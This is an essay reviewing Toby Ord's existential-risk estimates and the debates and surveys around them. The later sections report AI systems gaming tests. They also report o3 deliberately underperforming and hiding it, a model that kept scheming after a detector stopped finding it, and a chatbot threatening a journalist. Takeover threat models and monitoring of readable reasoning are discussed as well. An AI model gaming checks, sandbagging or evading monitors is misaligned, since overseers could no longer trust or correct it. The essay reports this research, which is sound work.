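*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) argues that even an unbiased forecaster will tend to exaggerate the risk at the top of a list. Suppose threat A has a 0.25 percent chance of ending humanity and threat B has a 1 percent chance. A forecaster who puts A at 2 percent, eight times too high, and B at 1.1 percent will wrongly rank A first. Overestimated threats move up the list and underestimated ones move down, so the threat ranked first has probably been overestimated. This is called the optimizer's curse. Companies that bid at auctions know it as the winner's curse and allow for it by bidding less than they think the prize is worth.

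To measure the effect, titotal simulated a forecaster who ranks 100 threats. The true probabilities follow a power law, with many small values and a few large ones. Each tenfold increase in probability makes threats at or above that level ten times rarer. Deaths from terrorist attacks and the energy of asteroid impacts follow similar patterns. The simulation produces the forecaster's estimates by multiplying or dividing each true probability by a random error. The errors are lognormal, meaning they form a bell curve when measured in powers of ten, and about two thirds of the estimates land within a factor of 100 of the truth. titotal ran the simulation several thousand times and compared the highest estimate in each run with that threat's true probability.

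| Settings | Typical (median) overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 100 threats, errors of about a factor of 100 | more than 50,000 times |
| 1,000 threats, same errors | about 1,000,000 times |
| 10 threats, same errors | about 1,000 times |
| More large threats, errors of about a factor of 30 | more than 100 times |
| 10 threats, many more large ones, errors of about a factor of 10, and a strong bias towards optimism | none (an underestimate) |

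Ord's table has eleven rows, although titotal argues that threats Ord considered and dismissed should count too. The size of the errors matters even more than the number of threats. With ten threats and titotal's original power law, errors of about a factor of 10 would inflate the top estimate roughly thirtyfold. Errors of a factor of 3, the margin in Ord's caption, would inflate it only about threefold, and correcting for that would lower the AI estimate from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 30. Both results are illustrative calculations, not titotal's. The argument therefore depends largely on how far off Ord's estimates could be, which is the question Aird raised.

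The commenter dan.pandori said that the choice of settings "fully explains" the result. The true risks in the simulation mostly lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, while the estimates range over about eight powers of ten. He thought real risks must differ by much more than a factor of 100. In reply, titotal ran the simulation with a wider range of true risks and smaller errors, and still found an overestimate of more than a hundredfold. Titotal also noted that experts' answers to some survey questions differ by 11 powers of ten. Dan.pandori conceded that he had little basis for assuming smaller errors. But a wide spread of answers shows only that many people are badly wrong, and careful forecasters may not be among them.

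Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the simulated forecaster never learns. Real people revise their estimates as evidence arrives, and several researchers became worried about AI separately, often long before anyone ranked it against other threats. In the post, titotal had suggested that an early overestimate spread through a small, closely connected community. That could explain why effective altruists agree, but it is less convincing for Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI whom Jack_S mentions, because they came to the subject from outside that community.

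In another version, titotal made half the threats well understood, with errors of about a factor of 10, and half speculative, with errors of about a factor of 100. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, when it was really about a quarter as dangerous. This result bears most directly on Ord's table, which puts AI at 100 times the risk of nuclear war. Ben Garfinkel, in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also noticed that people who study existential risk worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse, and used Ord's ranking as his example.

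Ord agreed with Koehler that his estimates follow this pattern, but he explained it differently. A long record can show that a risk is low, as it does for asteroids, whereas a new technology has no such record. Both explanations could be true. Ord's explanation justifies ranking AI above asteroids, but it doesn't show that he has corrected for the curse, and titotal found no sign that people who estimate existential risks usually correct for it.

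### What a high risk implies

David Thorstad accepts a high figure for the sake of argument and asks whether it makes reducing the risk more valuable. He first gave his answer in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and developed it in *High risk, low reward*. He takes his basic model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

Suppose every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of catastrophe, *r*, and every catastrophe causes extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is then (1 − *r*)^*i*. The expected value of the future is the sum of every century's value, weighted by the chance of surviving to its end, which comes to *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That is 5*v*, or five centuries' worth of value, at a risk of one in six, and 999*v* at one in a thousand.

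Suppose someone cuts this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f*. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all the later ones, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r* because a higher risk makes the reduction larger but the expected future shorter. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk is one in six or one in a thousand.

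Ord had explained this model to Wiblin and colleagues in 2020. It implies that if existential risk is small, there is a long future to protect, and he used that point against people who dismiss the risk because they think it is small. He admitted that the model was awkward for his allies, who usually base their case on the risk being high, and that it makes the work important but not "overwhelmingly important".

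Thorstad found that several ways of making the model more realistic don't help. If each century is worth more than the last, reducing risk becomes more valuable, but much more so when the risk is low. If value grows steadily, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* at a risk of 20 percent and 50*v* at 0.2 percent. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five ninths of one century's value when the risk is 20 percent.

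The change that does help is to assume that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils", and Ord's "precipice" is the same idea. The table shows Thorstad's results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20 percent a century during the dangerous period and then falls:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
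|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

A high risk today justifies a large effort to reduce it only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

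Ord expects the risk to fall because humanity will grow wiser and develop virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad says Ord gives few details of how this would happen, and he doubts the effect would be large enough. India and China each already contain more than 15 percent of the world's people, so a united humanity would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country has now. Thorstad argues that even if unity made safety twenty times as important to whoever governs, the change would be far smaller than the argument needs. Ord is right that humanity can't survive many centuries at a risk of one in six a century, but that is as compatible with humanity failing to survive as with the risk falling.

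Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas Ord and others blame technology. It also assumes societies divide their resources in the best way, which they rarely do for a benefit the whole world shares.

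Commenters on Thorstad's forum post, also called *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, thought he was asking too much of his opponents. One argued that a permanently high risk is just as surprising as a temporary one, and suggested that someone who woke in the forty-first century after a long sleep would not expect to find the world as dangerous as it is now. Another pointed out that the sleeper could only wake if humanity had survived, which already suggests that the risk fell. The first commenter later accepted that the risk might also rise and fall repeatedly.

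Thorstad leaves out one route to safety, in which advanced AI ends the dangerous period by managing the other risks. He says the questions it raises are too difficult for a single paper. Yet Ord's estimates imply a 40 percent chance that people build something more intelligent than themselves this century and remain in charge of their future. Thorstad's arguments don't cover what would happen to the risk after that.

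## Ord's 2024 reassessment and later estimates

Since *The Precipice* came out, the question people have asked Ord most often is how the risks have changed. He answered it in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave on 4 February 2024 at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area and posted as text that July. He had finished the book about five years earlier, before COVID-19, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and ChatGPT. The talk covers climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, which make up about 70 percent of the sum of the risks in the book's table. It doesn't revisit the "other" and "unforeseen" rows, which make up nearly all the rest.

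### Climate change and nuclear war

Ord thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen, because the most extreme outcomes have become less likely. Climate scientists long used four standard paths for future emissions, and many of the worst predictions assume the highest, RCP 8.5. Ord said the world is clearly not on that path and is heading somewhere between the lowest two. Many people had hoped for faster cuts, but most of the existential risk comes from the worst cases.

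Warming also depends on climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the temperature would rise if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled from its pre-industrial level. The doubling alone would add about 1.2°C, but water vapour and clouds add more, by an amount that is hard to estimate. When Ord wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, gave a two-thirds chance that the sensitivity was between 1.5 and 4.5°C. That left about a one in six chance of a higher figure, where Ord saw much of the existential risk. The panel has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C, and it is now 95 percent confident that the figure is below 5°C.

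These changes lower the estimate for different reasons. People made the world safer by cutting emissions below the level they would otherwise have reached. The climate's sensitivity did not change, but scientists learned more about it and found that the danger had been smaller all along. Ord said that people sometimes make other risks lower or higher too, and that sometimes "we've discovered that they always were".

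Ord thought nuclear risk had risen since he wrote the book, in which he had said that a war between great powers this decade seemed almost unthinkable. After Russia invaded Ukraine, there were calls for a no-fly zone, which could have put American and Russian forces in direct combat, and both countries talked about nuclear retaliation. Ord thought this was less dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis and that the tension had peaked before 2024, but that the situation was still much worse than anyone had expected when he was writing. Meanwhile, the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field.

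The world's stock of warheads had been falling since 1986, and Ord now thought it would most likely rise. One reason his estimate was no higher than 1 in 1,000 was that nobody knew how a war with the existing arsenals could kill everyone, or had a solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation. Larger arsenals would weaken that reason. He pointed out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was due to end in two years and couldn't be renewed again. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement, which makes a build-up easier but doesn't confirm his forecast that one would happen.

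### Pandemics and AI

Ord called the picture for pandemics mixed. COVID-19 exposed weak defences against an existential pandemic, though it was not one. People united against the virus for a few months and then divided along the usual national and political lines. Ord had thought highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but both disappointed him. Many biosecurity experts had expected governments to overspend on preparing for the next pandemic and then lose interest, but Britain and the United States never overspent. Gain-of-function research continued much as before, even though, according to Ord, credible investigations were about evenly split on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory.

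Scientists did, however, have several vaccines ready within a year, when experts had expected at least two. Ord was also excited about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could detect an unknown virus in waste water before anyone had symptoms. Better air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light could slow the spread of almost any airborne disease, natural or engineered, and research on them is of little use to an attacker. AI adds to the risk if chatbots help more people learn to make a pathogen. Ord didn't consider this a new kind of danger, because biotechnology was already becoming easier to use, but he thought AI would speed this up.

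His assessment of AI was mixed too. In 2019 the leading systems learned to win games such as Go, and nobody knew how to teach them human values. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, much of which is about people judging one another. Ord concluded that they now have plenty of information about ethics and that the difficulty is "making them care". He also thought it very important that language models are not inherently agents, meaning systems that act in the world to achieve a goal. The takeover he described in the book requires an agent, so it doesn't directly apply to them.

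Ord weighed this against the race between companies. In 2023 Microsoft used a language model to challenge Google's search business, and Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and quickly putting models into its products. Microsoft's chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist who had written a negative story about it. Ord thought it was imitating a vengeful character, not that it really wanted revenge, but he took the episode as a sign of what haste could lead to. But governments had started to pay attention. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Britain and the United States each set up a safety institute.

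### Why he gave no new numbers

Ord guessed that his audience would want new estimates, but he didn't give any, either for individual risks or for the total. He said that he had rounded the original figures, mostly to powers of ten, and that no risk had shifted enough to change them much.

For the smaller risks, that is a good reason. An estimate of 1 in 1,000, rounded to the nearest power of ten, covers everything from about 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 320. If the risk from nuclear war doubled and the risk from climate change halved, both would still round to 1 in 1,000, and the total would rise by about 0.04 percentage points.

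Rounding could conceal a much larger change in the AI estimate. If 1 in 10 is also a rounded power of ten, it covers roughly 3 to 32 percent. Ord's estimate of AI risk could then rise from 10 to 30 percent without changing the rounded figure, but the total would double to about 36 percent. His statement that AI risk had not clearly risen or fallen therefore leaves the total very uncertain.

### What has happened to his assumptions about AI

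Ord had said in the talk that people would probably be able to build powerful agents out of the passive language models of the time. In the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (November 2025), he said the systems had become "more like agents again", which he found "quite sad". Companies now train a model on human text first and then reward it for completing tasks, especially in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Ord compared the result to a clever student who cares only about marks. For example, a model that can see the three tests its program has to pass may write a program that does nothing except pass them.

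He also described an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The model was told that it wouldn't be released if it did too well on a test. It sometimes did badly on purpose, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to hide this. In another experiment, OpenAI tried to train this kind of scheming out of a model. By the end, OpenAI's detector found no scheming, but the model was still scheming. These results support Ord's worry in 2024 that a system could know what people value without caring about it.

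Ord also assumed that language models might level off near human ability. A model trained to predict human text improves quickly until it nears the human level of that text, and then has less to learn from it. Ord said that "without some new approach" such models might not surpass the best people in each field. Companies found a new approach in the same reward-based training that produced the agents, and in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* Ord said this training was already taking models past the human level in parts of coding and mathematics. As of late 2026, AI systems work as agents on long software tasks and have proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

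Ord discussed an early case with Wiblin in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 2 July 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how to place a given number of points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that a square grid was about as good as any arrangement. An OpenAI model found a slightly better one using a branch of mathematics that nobody had connected with the problem. Ord was impressed, but he noted that the model had disproved a conjecture rather than proved a new theorem, and that AI hadn't shown it could invent a new theory. AI systems have since proved major theorems, so only his second reservation still applies.

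Many models still reason in ordinary English, which lets researchers check their reasoning for signs of deception. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this was "like manna from heaven" for people who work on safety. He thinks companies should agree not to develop methods that make the reasoning unreadable, and that a researcher who published one might have done the worst piece of research in history.

### What Ord has said about the figure since

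80,000 Hours interviewed Ord again on 23 May 2025, and Wiblin asked whether his estimate of 1 in 10 for AI had gone up or down. "I'm not sure," Ord replied, adding that it was easier to tell for most other risks. He said AI had turned out to imitate human reasoning and not to be an agent by default, and he called these "real gifts" that owed more to chance than to anyone's efforts to make AI safe. But he was very concerned about racing, and he saw evidence that companies would cut corners to win.

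He also described a change that might allow more time. Companies had begun to improve their results by letting models do more computing on each question, and were relying less on training larger ones. If that continued, the first system able to do a person's job might cost $10,000 an hour to run instead of $1. Wiblin pointed out that there wouldn't be enough computing power for many copies of such a system to stage a takeover, and that researchers could study it before it became cheap. Ord agreed, but expected the price to fall eventually.

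By November 2025 Ord thought AI posed the greatest risk of any threat, at least for this decade. In the book he had called it the most speculative of the major risks, and he now considered it less so. He listed four ways it could lead to disaster:

- an AI system with its own goals takes control
- a person uses AI to seize power
- AI helps someone make a weapon that could cause extinction, such as an engineered virus
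- AI systems gradually outcompete people for income and influence

Ord said he didn't know which of these was the most dangerous, and that measures against one could make another worse. The list is broader than the "unaligned AI" category in his 2020 table, which clearly covers only the first. If he publishes a higher figure for AI, part of the increase could come from counting more kinds of disaster.

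In the July 2026 interview, which lasts more than two and a half hours, Ord did not restate his estimates of one in six or 1 in 10. He mentioned a 1 percent risk of extinction from AI only as an example, to show that even that small a chance would mean 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. The one in six figure therefore remains his estimate from 2020, and quoting it as his current view goes beyond what he has said.

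Much of the July interview was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones. Ord thinks this probably won't cause an explosion in ability, but he takes the possibility seriously because it could raise the risk. Capabilities could improve faster than safety research, and a system with the wrong goals could pass them on to its successors. Society would have fewer chances to learn from weaker versions, and the leading company could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.

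Ord was more hopeful about the human response, which his 2020 estimate already assumed. Wiblin reports that Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and prefers that word to "pause" because a pause implies that development will automatically restart. Ord expects the United States and China to become more willing to agree as the danger becomes visible. He compared this to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when he cancelled an American book tour about two weeks before the need became obvious to everyone. The comparison is less encouraging in light of his own 2024 account, in which people recognised the danger of COVID-19 once it arrived but stayed united for only a few months, and governments then did little to prepare for the next pandemic.

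### If smarter-than-human AI is almost certain

Progress in AI since 2020 makes Ord's 50 percent chance of smarter-than-human AI this century look low. In an illustration that is not Ord's, if such AI were nearly certain, and his 20 percent chance that people then lose control and his estimates for the other risks stayed the same, the risk from AI would double to about 20 percent. The total would rise to about 27 percent, or slightly more than one in four, if the risks are independent.

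Ord himself is not quite certain that transformative AI will arrive within a century. He told 80,000 Hours that he would give even odds of it arriving by 2038, defining it as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. He put the chance of it arriving within five years at about 20 percent, and gave an 80 percent chance that it takes between about three and 100 years, which leaves roughly a 10 percent chance that it takes longer. If the illustration uses 90 percent instead of near certainty, the risk from AI is 18 percent and the total is about 25 percent.

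The 20 percent chance of losing control could also have changed. If it fell to about 11 percent, a 90 percent chance of building such a system would still give the original 1 in 10. Ord has mentioned reasons to lower it, such as readable reasoning and more gradual progress, and reasons to raise it, such as racing and deceptive agents, but he hasn't said which are stronger.

### Other people's estimates

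Several groups have given estimates that people compare with Ord's. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute informally surveyed participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts on particular risks and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) tried to persuade one another. It then ran a smaller study of 22 people who disagreed about AI. The most recent survey, from February 2026, covers 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field.

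| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference participants, 2008 | Human extinction | Before 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next hundred years | 16.7% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction | By 2100 | 6% |
| Follow-up study, people worried about AI | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% |
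| Follow-up study, sceptics | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% |

The figures for the 2008 conference, the tournament and the summit are medians. The 2026 question covers more outcomes and a shorter period than the 2008 question, and different people answered it, so the rise from 19 percent to 25 percent does not necessarily show growing pessimism. The 2008 participants gave weapons based on molecular nanotechnology a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, the same as superintelligent AI, whereas Ord's table groups nanotechnology with several other dangers in a row of 1 in 50.

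The tournament experts' 6 percent is compatible with Ord's one in six because he also counts collapse and dystopia. The two estimates would agree if those outcomes made up almost two thirds of his total. The superforecasters' 1 percent is much harder to reconcile with Ord's estimate, since extinction would have to make up only about a seventeenth of his total. The averages also don't show the enormous disagreement about AI. Seven participants put the chance that it causes extinction by 2100 at zero, and the middle 90 percent of the other answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

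The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so its estimates may be out of date. When the organisers later checked the short-term questions, they found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, years earlier than most participants had expected. This is evidence against their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, but weaker evidence about whether people will lose control of it. In the follow-up study, the two sides still disagreed widely after long discussion, and they found no question that could be settled by 2030 and would greatly reduce their disagreement.

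The summit survey is the most recent, but its participants are the least likely to represent experts in general, because most people who work full time on existential risk have already decided that the risk is high. Critics objected that the organisers invite people who share an outlook, and that some participants had read essays arguing for particular priorities before they answered. One of the organisers replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. Even in this group, estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine of the 59 people gave 70 percent or more.

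Survey respondents also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. This respondent thought disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another counted disempowerment only if few or no human values survived, which is closer to Ord's definition. The survey may also leave out some disasters that Ord counts, such as a permanent human dictatorship, because humans would still hold power. In a separate question, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take over.

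Respondents who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Half of the respondents expected AI able to do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy by 2033.
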